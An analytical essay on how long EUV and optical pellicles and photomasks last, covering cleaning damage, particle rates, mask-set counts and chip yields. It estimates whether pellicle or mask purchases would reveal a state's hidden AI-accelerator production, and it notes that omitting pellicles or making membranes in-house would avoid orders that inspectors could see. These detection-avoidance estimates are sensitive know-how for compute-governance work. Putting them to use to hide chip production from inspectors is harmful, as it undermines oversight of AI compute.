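EUV pellicles need special machines to mount, remove and inspect them. The Korean supplier FST designs such machines for wafer fabs as well as mask shops, and a fab that owns them can change a pellicle without sending the mask away. Even a manually operated mounter costs tens of billions of won, according to the Korean trade paper The Elec (25 billion won is about $18 million). Christopher Progler of the mask maker Photronics told Semiconductor Engineering's 2025 panel that each supplier of EUV masks has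 its own pellicle design and mounting method.

### Optical pellicles wear out very slowly

The film of a 193-nanometre pellicle is a fluoropolymer, a plastic related to Teflon. Sakurai, Shirasaki and colleagues (1999), in *Pellicle for ArF excimer laser photolithography*, found that the laser slowly etches the film, which becomes thinner and rougher and lets less light through, although its chemistry stays the same. The change in thickness also distorts the image a little. Miyazaki, Uematsu and Ogawa (1999), in *Impact of pellicle damage on patterning characteristics in ArF lithography*, estimated that a 1 percent change in transmittance shifts the critical dimension by 0.6 nanometres.

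Sakurai and colleagues estimated that their film would last for 70 kJ/cm² of exposure, or 480,000 wafers, which implies a dose of about 0.15 J/cm² per wafer. At the 0.3 to 0.5 J/cm² used in the later mask studies, the same film would last for 140,000 to 230,000 wafers. Miyazaki and colleagues estimated that the best pellicles of the time would last more than a year. Both estimates were forecasts, because fabs had not yet started volume production with 193-nanometre light.

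Tseng, Chiou and colleagues (2009) improved the boxes in which a memory-chip factory kept its masks, then counted the wafers each mask printed before it needed cleaning. The average was over 170,000 and the maximum was 300,000. Pellicles come off only for cleaning, so they must have lasted at least that long.

Their highest recorded dose was 1.2 million joules per square centimetre. If that is the dose at the wafer, as its size suggests, the mask received at least a sixteenth of it, or 75 kJ/cm². This is slightly more than the lifetime dose Sakurai and colleagues had predicted, which supports their laboratory estimate.

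A pellicle may have to be replaced while its film is still good. Grenon and colleagues studied a memory factory where deposits appeared under the pellicles about six months after a new product went into production. Film from an affected mask had lost no transmission, and they suspected that the deposits came from the glue, the frame and cleaning residues. That factory used 248-nanometre light, which is gentler than shorter wavelengths. *Characterization and reduction of pellicle degradation due to haze formation* (Penley and Bekka, 2017) does report degraded pellicles alongside haze in a flash-memory factory. Widening the gap between the pattern and the edge of the pellicle greatly raised the dose a mask could take before it needed cleaning and a new pellicle.

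A hidden programme that prints 5,000 wafers would use up about 3 percent of the average pellicle lifetime that Tseng and colleagues measured, so wear would not force it to replace any optical pellicles. Accidents and ageing glue might, but inspectors would learn nothing from a few extra orders, because an optical pellicle costs only about $600 and fabs worldwide buy them. This applies to every mask in a fab that prints entirely at 193 nanometres, as China's advanced fabs do.

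### Why an EUV membrane is harder to make

Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, so the pellicle membrane can be only some tens of nanometres thick, yet it has to span a frame more than ten centimetres across. The light crosses the membrane twice, so one that transmits 90 percent on each pass delivers 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, and the scanner has to slow down to deliver the same dose.

Polysilicon pellicles also reflect deep ultraviolet light, which the EUV source produces along with EUV, so the scanner needs an extra filter to block it. Ezequiel Russell of Micron told Semiconductor Engineering's panel that the filter reduces throughput by another 20 percent. With both losses, the scanner runs at about 65 percent of its original speed.

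The membrane heats up as it absorbs light, and there is almost no air to carry the heat away. Nenni, in *TSMC Repurposing Old Fabs to Bring EUV Pellicle Production In-House*, describes local temperatures of nearly 1,000 °C at the mask with today's 400-watt sources. A thinner membrane absorbs less light but breaks more easily. The heating will get worse, because the industry plans sources of 800 and even 1,000 watts, according to *Towards a 1000W-compatible EUV pellicle* (2024).

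Hydrogen also attacks the membrane. EUV scanners contain hydrogen at about 5 pascals, a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, to keep the mirrors clean. *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) explains that the EUV light turns this gas into a thin plasma, whose radicals and ions are highly reactive. They remove carbon from the mirrors, but the most promising new pellicles are themselves made of carbon nanotubes. According to *CNT Pellicles Explained*, by an investor who writes as silentvalue, the hydrogen slowly converts the nanotubes into gases such as methane. A coating slows the attack but lets less light through.

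Other membranes can oxidise. *Investigating the Degradation of EUV Transmittance of an EUV Pellicle Membrane* describes how oxygen may enter a deposited film through a network of tiny voids, so that the film lets through less and less light. A pellicle can therefore reach the end of its useful life without breaking.

### How long EUV pellicles last

The shortest lifetimes come from two sets of results published in 2025 by S&S Tech, a Korean pellicle maker, and summarised by the lithography writer Fred Chen in *Mask Contamination*. With a 400-watt source, the transmittance of a metal silicide membrane fell from 92 to 90 percent after 4 hours, and the membrane ruptured after 5. A carbon nanotube membrane lasted 13 hours in scanner conditions, but only with a special surface treatment and a coating. Hydrogen radicals had begun to damage the nanotubes after 3 hours.

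The number of wafers these hours represent depends on the scanner's speed. ASML rates its recent standard EUV machines at 160 to 220 wafers an hour. Chen assumes roughly 1,500 a day in practice, or about 62 an hour. The third column of the table converts the figures given in hours at 62 to 220 wafers an hour, and the figure given in days at 1,500 wafers a day.

| Membrane | Reported life | Approximate wafers | Reported by |
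|---|---|---|---|
| Metal silicide, 400 W | 5 hours | 300–1,100 | Chen |
| Carbon nanotube, coated | 13 hours | 800–2,900 | Chen |
| Type not stated, TSMC | 3–4 days | 4,500–6,000 | Chen |
| Carbon nanotube | about 5,000 wafers | 5,000 | silentvalue |
| Carbon nanotube | under 10,000 wafers | under 10,000 | Semiconductor Engineering |

The TSMC figure is second-hand. *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles* (Chen, 2025) cites a report that the company was reluctant to use pellicles that cost over $10,000 each and would have to be replaced so often. The figure of 5,000 wafers is also second-hand, from a late-2025 paper that silentvalue links to ASML. It agrees with *Multilayered EUV pellicle* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which calls it challenging for a pellicle to stay stable for more than 5,000 wafers while passing over 90 percent of the light. The last row comes from Russell, who added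 that nanotube pellicles "completely shatter into a million pieces inside the scanner" when they fail.

The conversions from hours probably understate pellicle lifetime. In a scanner, the moving band of light reaches each spot on the pellicle only part of the time, so if a test lights one spot continuously, five hours of testing could correspond to many more wafers than the table suggests. The figures originally given in wafers are a better guide.

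Some claims are much higher. Pellicle developers have reported between 5,000 and 50,000 wafers, depending on the membrane, the source power and the resist. TSMC said in 2024 that its own pellicles lasted four times as long as commercial ones (Shilov, 2024, *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*), but it did not give the number of wafers. If the commercial ones lasted 5,000 wafers, TSMC's would last 20,000.

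It is not clear how widely TSMC was using them at the time. Chen cites a 2023 TSMC paper reporting that the company had just finished its pellicle infrastructure but had not yet put it into production. Since then TSMC has begun converting Fab 3, an old plant in Hsinchu, to make EUV membranes itself. Nenni says TSMC wants to lower costs, shorten replacement cycles and gain more control over supply, and he expects it to test the results in its 2-nanometre and A16 processes. He puts the price of an EUV pellicle at nearly $30,000, while The Elec puts it at about 100 million won, or some $70,000.

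Samsung has also moved toward using EUV pellicles. In 2023 it was holding back, probably because it feared that a broken pellicle would stop the line, according to a Korean report reproduced in *2023 Status of EUV pellicle use* (Chen, 2023). By January 2026 it had ordered 25 billion won of pellicle-handling equipment from FST for its new fab in Taylor, Texas, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Accelerates Taylor Fab Ramp-Up, Domestic EUV Pellicles Reportedly Enter U.S. Line* (2026).

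### Would pellicle orders give a hidden fab away?

The number of EUV pellicles that a fab needs follows from a formula that silentvalue uses to forecast the market:

$$P = \frac{W \times \ell}{L}$$

The number of pellicles needed is P = Wℓ/L, where W is the number of wafers, ℓ the number of EUV layers on each wafer and L the life of a pellicle in wafers. For Samsung's Taylor fab, silentvalue assumes 600,000 wafers a year, 25 EUV layers and a life of 7,500 wafers, which gives 2,000 pellicles a year. This estimate may be high, because it assumes a pellicle on every EUV mask and because silentvalue is betting on Canatu, a maker of nanotube membranes.

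A hidden programme prints so few wafers that the formula needs a correction, because every mask needs at least one pellicle. The next table applies the corrected formula to two programmes whose design has 20 EUV masks. One prints 5,000 wafers, enough for roughly 100,000 large accelerators, and the other prints 50,000.

| Pellicle life in wafers | Pellicles for 5,000 wafers | Pellicles for 50,000 wafers |
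|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 20 |

If a pellicle lasts for 5,000 wafers or more, the smaller programme needs only the 20 it starts with. Pellicles become a recurring purchase only if they are as fragile as the hourly tests suggest, or if the programme is much larger. Freezing the design doesn't affect how often they need replacing, because wear depends on the number of wafers, though a programme of 5,000 wafers may be too short to wear anything out.

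Even a hundred pellicles would be hard to notice if they were used on a hidden line inside a declared fab the size of Taylor. They would amount to 5 percent of the fab's normal use in one year, and the programme might spread them over several years. To detect the excess, inspectors would have to know the average life of a pellicle to within a few percent, but the published figures differ by a factor of ten or more. Inspectors would also learn less from an order for pellicles than from an order for masks, because the membrane has no pattern. If a chipmaker produces its own membranes, as TSMC plans to, there is no outside order for inspectors to see, as is the case with in-house mask shops.

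A separate, undeclared EUV fab would be easier to spot, because few companies make EUV pellicles. Besides S&S Tech, FST and TSMC, they include Mitsui Chemicals, which planned to bring nanotube pellicles to market in 2025–26 with the Belgian research centre imec, according to Optics and Photonics News' *Imec and Mitsui Partner on Key EUV Lithography Component*. An order from a buyer with no declared EUV scanner would be suspicious even if it were for only 20 pellicles. The register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, which lists EUV pellicles, could flag such an order. It would be a backup, because the fab would first need an EUV scanner, and most proposals already track scanners.

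### Printing without a pellicle

A state could also leave the pellicles off its EUV masks, as much of the industry has done. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*, TSMC said that it had chosen masks without pellicles to let more light through, and it developed a dry-cleaning method to remove particles. Micron does not use pellicles because they reduce throughput. As late as September 2025, Chen wrote that EUV users generally did not use them.

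Memory makers can more easily do without pellicles because their chips contain spare cells that can replace faulty ones, so a particle on the mask need not ruin a chip. Harry Levinson told Semiconductor Engineering's panel that the maker of an 800-square-millimetre graphics processor, about the size of the H100, would probably want a pellicle to avoid fatal defects. A field holds only one chip of that size, so a badly placed particle would spoil every chip printed from the mask until somebody noticed.

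How much this would cost depends on how often particles land. Chen's *Mask Contamination* gives several rates. ASML's target was one particle per 10,000 wafers, Micron recently assumed one per 20,000, and the Korean memory maker SK hynix had earlier seen as many as one a day. Chen adds that a fab may have to inspect wafers about once every 100 to catch a dirty mask in time.

In the earlier example, 20 EUV masks each print 5,000 wafers, for a total of 100,000 wafer exposures. At ASML's target rate, the masks would pick up ten particles over the programme. If the fab checked every 100 wafers, each particle would spoil about 50 wafers on average before the fab found it, so the programme would lose about 500 of its 5,000 wafers, or 10 percent. Micron's rate would halve the loss. At SK hynix's worst rate, assuming 1,500 wafers a day, the masks would pick up about 67 particles and the programme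 would lose up to two-thirds of its wafers.

The estimate errs on the high side because some particles land where they do no harm, and because a fab that finds a defect before etching can strip the resist and print the layer again. However, the estimate also assumes a scanner as clean as those of the leading chipmakers, who needed years to reach that level. TSMC reported cutting particle contamination on its masks tenfold between 2019 and 2023.

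A loss of 5 to 10 percent of the wafers, plus a thousand inspections, would annoy a commercial manufacturer but would hardly stop a state. Using a pellicle with 90 percent transmittance also reduces the light by about a fifth. Going without one is therefore realistic even for large accelerators, provided that the scanner is clean, and it eliminates pellicle orders. Masks would need more cleaning, but at ASML's target rate, ten particles on 20 masks would require one extra cleaning for every second mask, which is a small burden unless EUV masks tolerate cleaning very badly.

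## How long does an EUV mask last?

An EUV mask in a well-run fab probably lasts for between 40,000 and 200,000 wafers. Micron's optical masks last longer, for hundreds of thousands of wafers, but even the low end of the EUV range is eight times the 5,000 wafers that a hidden programme would print to make 100,000 large accelerators. The range is wide because chipmakers publish little about how long their EUV masks survive in production, and most of what they have published concerns cleaning.

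Cleaning matters more for EUV masks than for optical masks because so many EUV masks are used without a pellicle. Before EUV reached production, Gallagher, Wood and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *A lifetime study of EUV masks* that a pellicle protects an optical mask throughout its life, while a bare EUV mask collects dirt in the scanner and has to be cleaned repeatedly.

### What an EUV mask is made of, and what attacks it

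The base of the mask is a plate of glass that hardly expands when it warms. The mirror on top of it is usually 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon films, about 300 nanometres thick in total. A cap of ruthenium, a metal that resists corrosion, covers the mirror and is only 2 to 2.5 nanometres thick. Above the cap is the absorber, traditionally a tantalum compound about 60 nanometres thick. The mask maker etches openings in the absorber to form the pattern, and in those openings only the cap protects the mirror.

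Particles are the most frequent problem. In *Defectivity Improvements Enabling HVM for EUV Scanners*, a 2019 presentation from ASML, Van de Kerkhof, Cloin and colleagues put the smallest harmful particle at about 52 nanometres for 7-nanometre chips. Some of the dirt is tin, because the light source makes EUV by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. According to *EUV optics lifetime* (2016), a 1-nanometre layer of tin on a mirror absorbs about 10 percent of the light, while 10 nanometres of carbon absorb only about 5 percent.

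Carbon also grows on the mask as a thin film, but this is mostly harmless and the scanner removes it. *EUV masks*, a presentation by Philipsen, Thakare and colleagues from the research centre imec, reported that 1 to 2 nanometres of carbon had a negligible effect on printing. It also described masks stored in cleanroom air, very clean dry air or the scanner's own vacuum store. After storage in air, feature widths drifted over the first few wafers of a batch of ten, until the EUV light had cleaned the mask. Surface measurements after a day in air showed that the ruthenium had oxidised slightly and carbon had grown. EUV exposure reversed both changes.

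Oxidation becomes permanent when it reaches the silicon under the cap. The SUSS report (2015), from a German maker of mask-cleaning equipment, explains that oxygen passes through the thin ruthenium cap in the openings of the pattern and turns the top silicon film into silicon dioxide. The oxide takes up more room than the silicon, so it pushes the cap upwards until the metal peels off. Little oxygen gets through where the absorber covers the cap. *Ruthenium (Ru) peeling and predicting robustness of the capping layer* (2014) traced peeling after heating and ultraviolet cleaning to the same cause, and a computer model of the stresses agreed with the experiments. Chen cites a 2025 TSMC paper that found the same mechanism, with the oxygen coming from the cleaning process.

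Hydrogen from the scanner can also lift the cap. It gets into the upper layers, collects where two films meet and forms blisters, which spoil the pattern.

The main threat to the absorber is the cleaning fluid, which etches it and changes the width of the lines. The usual mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide attacks tantalum absorbers but does little damage to the ruthenium. Cleaners based on oxygen radicals remove carbon better but damage the ruthenium badly. A cleaning recipe therefore has to remove the dirt without damaging either material.

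### How often particles land

ASML measures contamination by inspecting a mask, exposing wafers with it and inspecting it again. It then calculates the number of new particles per 10,000 wafers. In one example from van de Kerkhof and colleagues, a mask had 74 defects at the start and gained three more over 750 wafers, or 40 per 10,000. A rate based on three particles is very uncertain, and tests this short cannot show whether a scanner meets a target of one per 10,000 wafers.

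The EUV light itself caused much of the particle contamination. When ASML began testing with the light on in 2016, it found over 100 times more particles than before. The light creates a hydrogen plasma that charges loose particles and helps electric fields pull them off surfaces. ASML responded with cleaner parts, a protective curtain of flowing hydrogen and bursts of gas to flush out loose dirt before the first wafers were exposed. It also found that the back of a mask was charged to about 650 volts when the mask left the scanner. Keeping the EUV light on during unloading reduced this to about 35 volts.

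By early 2019 the results were approaching ASML's target of less than one particle per 10,000 wafers. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues put the ultimate requirement at about one particle a month, or one per 45,000 wafers for a scanner that prints 1,500 a day.

TSMC started with far more fallen particles. It began developing a way to analyse them in 2018, and by 2020 it had cut their number from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits. The next table gives the published rates on the same scale.

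| Source of the rate | Particles per 10,000 wafers |
|---|---|
| TSMC, before its improvements | hundreds |
| SK hynix, worst reported rate, at 1,500 wafers a day | about 7 |
| TSMC, 2020 | single digits |
| ASML, production target | below 1 |
| Micron, recent assumption | 0.5 |
| ASML, ultimate requirement | about 0.2 |

The rates are only roughly comparable, since companies may count particles of different sizes. SK hynix's rate of one particle a day dates from 2015, when scanners were slower, so its rate per wafer was probably higher than the table shows. Micron's figure is an assumption in a study of mask life.

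TSMC credits two changes. Its engineers analysed the particles to find their sources, which they then removed. They also replaced the traditional wash in water and chemicals with an automated dry-cleaning technique, which they introduced in all the company's 12-inch fabs in January 2020. TSMC reports that its masks now spend over 80 percent more of their time in use and last longer, but it does not say how many wafers a mask lasts for. It has not explained how the dry cleaning works, but Semiconductor Engineering suggested looking for clues in one of TSMC's patents.

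Dry cleaning can extend a mask's life by reducing the number of wet cleanings it needs. Suppose a mask can survive ten wet cleanings and every particle requires one. At five particles per 10,000 wafers, the mask would reach its limit after 20,000 wafers. At 200 particles per 10,000 wafers, it would reach its limit after 500 wafers. A fab with a dirty scanner therefore needs a way to remove particles without washing the mask, or it has to tolerate some of them.

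### How many cleanings a mask survives

Early experiments were encouraging. Around 2010, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Intel repeatedly cleaned one of two identical new masks and kept the other as a reference. They used a standard two-step wash, with sulfuric acid and peroxide to remove organic dirt, then an ammonia solution and high-frequency sound to remove particles. At intervals they printed lines 40 and 36 nanometres wide with both masks on the same day, so that any drift in the printing equipment would affect both.

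*EUV mask surface cleaning effects on lithography process performance*, by George, Baclea-an and colleagues, reports no change larger than the normal variation between wafers after eight cleanings. *22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, by George, Chen and colleagues, extends the test to 22 cleanings and reports that the range of exposures that gave acceptable lines and the roughness of the line edges both stayed within the normal variation. A companion plate reflected as much EUV light after 23 cleanings as it had at the start. A similar test with 33 cleanings also found minimal degradation.

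These masks faced easier conditions than production masks. They were clean to begin with, and they printed test wafers on a small research machine instead of tens of thousands of wafers in a fab. The line widths on the wafer were also uncertain by about 2 nanometres, which is tolerable for a 40-nanometre line but would matter on a modern EUV layer, where lines can be around 15 nanometres wide.

Other results from the same period were worse. The SUSS report refers to earlier studies in which only a few cleanings damaged the cap. According to Chen, Samsung found in 2015 that the standard acid and peroxide mixture could change the width of absorber features after as few as ten cleanings. The number of cleanings a mask tolerates evidently depends on the recipe and the materials. Engineers had hoped for far more, and in 2016 some still expected that a mask without a pellicle would have to withstand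 up to 100.

In 2025, Micron engineers carried out what Chen calls the most recent comprehensive study of how cleaning affects a mask's performance. They examined how well EUV masks printed through repeated cleanings, taking account of the random defects that are common in EUV printing. A single cleaning changed the width and side walls of features in a "low-n" absorber, a newer type that shifts the phase of the light to sharpen the image. After ten cleanings, some vulnerable two-dimensional features (shapes more complicated than long straight lines) printed properly over a significantly smaller range of focus and exposure.

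Micron's result may be compatible with the Berkeley one. Straight lines are the easiest shapes to print, and Micron was testing a newer absorber and looking for subtler effects. Micron's result also doesn't establish when a mask is no longer usable. If ten cleanings make some features harder to print, a fab might still get good chips by controlling focus and exposure more tightly.

An accelerator might tolerate more cleanings than a memory chip from the same generation. *Mask-Wafer Co-Optimization for High-NA EUV Readiness in Advanced DRAM*, a Micron study led by Nair, reports that memory now has significantly tighter limits on variation than comparable logic chips. Nair attributes around 20 percent of the total variation to the mask and expects that share to grow as features shrink. The features in a frozen design do not shrink, so its tolerances stay as they were when production began.

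### From cleanings to wafers

Chen estimates mask life from these results by assuming one cleaning every two weeks, or about every 20,000 wafers, and a limit of ten cleanings. The mask then lasts for 10 × 20,000 = 200,000 wafers, or 133 days of constant use at 1,500 wafers a day. Chen rounds this to two replacements a year and calls such a rate unheard of for optical masks. Al Ramiah and colleagues list EUV masks beside gases and photoresists, which seems reasonable for a fab that prints one design round the clock.

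Both inputs are uncertain. The interval of 20,000 wafers comes from Micron's assumed particle rate, and ten cleanings is the point at which some features had clearly deteriorated. Other values give very different lifetimes:

| Wafers per cleaning | 5 cleanings | 10 cleanings | 22 cleanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 44,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 220,000 |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 440,000 |

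The first row corresponds to five particles per 10,000 wafers, with one wet cleaning per particle. Even in that row's worst case, a mask lasts twice as long as a programme of 5,000 wafers requires. A mask would fall short only if it needed cleaning more often than every 1,000 wafers and also failed after five cleanings.

Pellicles could lengthen or shorten this life. They keep particles off the pattern, but replacing one usually means cleaning the mask too. If a pellicle lasts 5,000 wafers, the mask would reach ten cleanings after 50,000 wafers, a quarter of Chen's estimate for a bare mask. Chen also cites a Samsung warning that pellicles interfere with the hydrogen that helps keep the mask surface clean, so a covered mask might need cleaning more often.

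### Damage from the light and the hydrogen

Chen's estimate assumes that cleaning wears the mask out before exposure does, but there is some evidence for a shorter life. A report of damage to an EUV mask after about 40,000 wafers prompted exposure tests at EBL2, a machine at the Dutch research institute TNO that ages masks quickly with intense EUV light. The 40,000-wafer figure is a fifth of Chen's and probably reflects an early generation of masks, but it is one of the few based on the number of wafers printed.

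Hayase, Ishida and colleagues, in *Boosting blister formation on EUV masks by hydrogen and water vapor*, ran a similar test at a Japanese synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense light. They exposed small pieces of mask to this light in hydrogen until blisters appeared. They tested unpatterned blanks with a film that the manufacturer had deliberately made to stick badly, unpatterned blanks from the standard process, and pieces of patterned mask made from a different manufacturer's blanks.

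They reported doses, which a version of the earlier formula for optical masks can convert into wafers. EUV light loses about a third of its strength at each reflection, and it reflects off the mask and then six more mirrors before it reaches the wafer. With 80 exposures per wafer and a resist that needs 40 millijoules per square centimetre, the dose on the mask for each wafer is

$$D = \frac{80 \times 0.04}{16 \times (2/3)^7} \approx 3.4 \text{ J/cm}^2$$

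This is around ten times the dose on an optical mask, mainly because the mirrors lose so much light. The last column of the table shows the measured doses divided by 3.4 joules.

| Sample | Hydrogen | Water vapour | Dose at first blister | Approximate wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened blank | 5 Pa | no | none by about 1,030 kJ/cm² | over 300,000 |
| Weakened blank | 5 Pa | yes | 622 kJ/cm² | 180,000 |
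| Patterned mask | 5 Pa | no | 179 kJ/cm² | 52,000 |
| Patterned mask | 5 Pa | yes | 109 kJ/cm² | 32,000 |
| Standard blank | 70 Pa | yes | none by 986 kJ/cm² | over 290,000 |

A pressure of 5 pascals is typical of a scanner. Water vapour at only about a thousandth of a pascal reduced the patterned mask's life by 39 percent. The blisters formed between the ruthenium cap and the top silicon film, where oxidation also makes the cap peel. Hayase and colleagues found more oxidation in the samples exposed with water vapour present, which suggests that blistering and oxidation worsen each other.

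The patterned masks blistered at a dose close to that of the reported 40,000 wafers, while the standard blank survived far more hydrogen and several times the dose. How a mask is made therefore seems to matter more than anything the fab does. Hayase and colleagues worked with AGC, which supplied the blanks, and the patterned pieces were made from a competitor's material, so the comparison is not a neutral ranking of suppliers.

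The number of wafers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The assumed reflectivity alone has a large effect, because the formula raises it to the seventh power. The test also delivered the equivalent of tens of thousands of wafers' exposure in about an hour, so the hydrogen had much less time to spread through the films than it would in a fab. In one check that supports counting by dose, Hayase and colleagues reduced the light by about 40 percent, and the weakened blank blistered at nearly the same total dose, within 6 percent.

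Researchers are still improving the methods. De Rooij-Lohmann, Mukherjee and colleagues tested ways to detect changes inside the films before damage becomes obvious (*Novel metrology for mask degradation*, 2024). After they heated the samples, one technique, which measures chemical composition layer by layer, revealed changes near the surface and deeper down. The 2025 conference proceedings from Melvin and Philipsen include a first trial, at EBL2, of applying a voltage to a mask to age it faster.

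### What the industry expects

Expert opinion also suggests that EUV masks don't last as long as optical masks. The eBeam Initiative, an industry group for electron-beam mask making, surveys specialists every year. According to Semiconductor Engineering, 45 percent of those surveyed in 2024 thought that an EUV mask without a pellicle lasts less than 40 percent as long as a 193-nanometre immersion mask with one. The 2025 survey had participants from 51 companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) reports that 57 percent of participants thought that pellicles would extend the life of an EUV mask by up to three times.

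These are opinions, and many of the participants work on chip design, software or equipment and have probably never had to retire an EUV mask. Glen Scheid of Micron, who has had to retire one, thought the answers varied because companies were at different stages of adopting EUV. He added that some contamination on a bare mask may be impossible to remove, and that handling a mask for frequent inspections puts it at risk. Naoya Hayashi of Dai Nippon Printing said his company had no lifetime data yet, but he expected a short life because every cleaning changes the width of the mask's features and its electrical resistance.

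In a 2023 talk cited by Chen, Scheid had been more specific, saying that he expected optical masks to last five times as long as EUV masks. If "hundreds of thousands of wafers" from an optical mask means 200,000 to 500,000, an EUV mask would last for 40,000 to 100,000. For Chen's estimate of 200,000 wafers per EUV mask to fit the same ratio, an optical mask would have to last for a million, so the estimate is probably somewhat high for Micron's masks. It might still be right for a logic chip with looser tolerances.

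### New caps, absorbers and cleaning methods

Mask makers are working on all three weak points. TSMC's 2025 paper on oxygen damage evaluated a new capping layer and won first prize for best presentation at that year's Photomask Technology conference. Second prize went to a method that uses a rubbery stamp to lift particles smaller than 50 nanometres off EUV masks, according to the proceedings from Melvin and Philipsen. Another dry method adds a tiny manipulator to an electron-beam mask repair machine to pick off particles. Both methods would avoid a wet cleaning, though they suit a mask with a few particles better than one covered in them.

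New absorbers could make EUV masks harder to clean at first. Chipmakers want thinner films and films that shift the phase of the light, because these give sharper images, and the candidates include alloys of platinum and ruthenium. The low-n film that changed after one cleaning at Micron belongs to this newer group. An abstract reproduced in *A couple of interesting EUV defect reports from SPIE this week* describes an attempt to clean platinum-based masks at lower temperatures. The researchers put tin oxide particles on the masks and washed them in the usual acid and peroxide mixture in darkness, under ultraviolet light and under green light. Green light removed the most particles, and brighter light worked better. The researchers measured particle removal, so the result does not yet show that the masks last longer.

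A frozen design would gain little from these improvements unless its owner replaced the masks. Changing the absorber also changes how the pattern prints, so the owner would have to recalculate the pattern and test it again. A new cap or a gentler cleaning method would be easier to adopt.

### Why fabs keep duplicates, and how slow production changes the sums

Commercial fabs often own several copies of the same EUV mask. At the 2025 panel, Harry Levinson attributed the rising number of EUV masks to their short life, the need to clean and requalify them, and the growing number of EUV layers. To requalify a mask after cleaning, the fab inspects it and checks that it still prints correctly. If cleaning and requalification took three days, as a wet cleaning did for an optical mask in 2008, a mask that printed for two weeks between cleanings would be unavailable for 3 of every 17 days, or 18 percent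 of the time. A fab with expensive scanners and customers waiting would rather have a second mask, even though Levinson estimated that an EUV mask costs around six times as much as an optical one.

A hidden programme that can tolerate delays could wait for its mask to come back. It would still have reason to keep a spare, because a single accident or a particle that cannot be removed could otherwise stop production.

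A mask also lasts longer in calendar time when production is slow, because most of the wear comes from printing wafers. The next table shows how long a mask would take to reach each end of the range.

| Wafers printed | Time to 40,000 wafers | Time to 200,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 a day | 27 days | 4.4 months |
| 5,000 a month | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 a month | 3.3 years | 17 years |
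| 5,000 over five years | 40 years | 200 years |

The first row shows a mask's lifetime in a scanner that never changes masks. Faster scanners would shorten it further. In March 2026 Chen estimated in *Exposing EUV* that real production runs at under 100 wafers an hour. At exactly 100 an hour without a break, a mask would reach 200,000 wafers in 83 days.

The last row is not a forecast, because at such low volumes other things would end the mask's life first. A mask can pick up particles each time it moves between its storage box and the scanner, and a fab that prints small batches moves it more often per wafer. Oxygen can also keep acting on the cap while the mask is in storage. The storage effects that Philipsen and colleagues described were reversible, but the times they gave were only one day and three days. EUV went into volume production only around 2019, so even the oldest production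 masks have had less than a decade to age.

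## How many mask sets would a hidden AI chip programme need?

One mask set is usually enough to print 100,000 large accelerators, though a cautious programme would probably want two or three so that an accident could not stop it. A million accelerators would take only a few sets, unless the masks wore out unusually fast. These estimates are the number of wafers needed divided by the number a mask can print before it wears out. A fab needs more wafers if it gets fewer working chips from each one, and an advanced fab without EUV machines can get very few.

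### Chips per wafer

Engineers estimate the number of whole chips on a round wafer with a standard approximation:

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

Here N is the number of chips, d the diameter of the wafer and A the area of one chip. The formula divides the area of the wafer by the area of a chip, then subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an H100 chip of 814 square millimetres, it gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole chips.

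Huawei uses smaller dies (single pieces of silicon) and packages two in each chip. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. By the same formula, a wafer holds 80 of the 910C's dies or 143 of the 950's.

### How many of the chips work

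Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. The public figures for China's 7-nanometre-class production are second-hand, and they disagree. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, cite a Financial Times report from early 2025 that the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40 percent at SMIC and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* describes the bank's forecast of 30 percent for SMIC's AI chips by the end of that year. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 20 percent for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer.

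These reports cover different dies and may define a working chip differently, so a range of 20 to 60 percent seems fair. Part of the problem is multi-patterning, which CNAS says reduces yields dramatically. Size is another part. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield Y shrinks exponentially with the area of the die:

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A yield of 30 percent on a 665-square-millimetre die implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre. The same production line would have a yield of 23 percent on dies the size of an H100 and 48 percent on dies of 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the Ascend 950's dies so much smaller.

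The next table shows how many wafers a programme would need for H100-sized chips at three yields.

| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 chips | Wafers for a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| 30% | 19 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 20% | 13 | 7,900 | 79,000 |

More chips fail during packaging. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told the Washington think tank CSIS that about 75 percent of Ascend 910Cs survive this step. At that rate, every wafer count in the table rises by a third. But a dead area doesn't always make a die useless. Tom's Hardware notes that a maker can sell some faulty dies as slower products, and a state short of chips would surely use them.

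A large chip from a fab without EUV also performs worse than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the H100's performance, although its two dies together have nearly the same area. A programme would therefore need 200,000 such chips to match 100,000 H100s. With 143 dies on a wafer, a yield of 48 percent and a 75 percent survival rate in packaging, each wafer provides about 26 finished chips, or 13 H100-equivalents, so the programme would need around 7,700 wafers.

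This nearly matches the table's figure for H100-sized chips at a 20 percent yield. A rather pessimistic rule of thumb is therefore 8,000 wafers per 100,000 H100-equivalents. A fab with EUV machines and decent yields would need perhaps a third of that.

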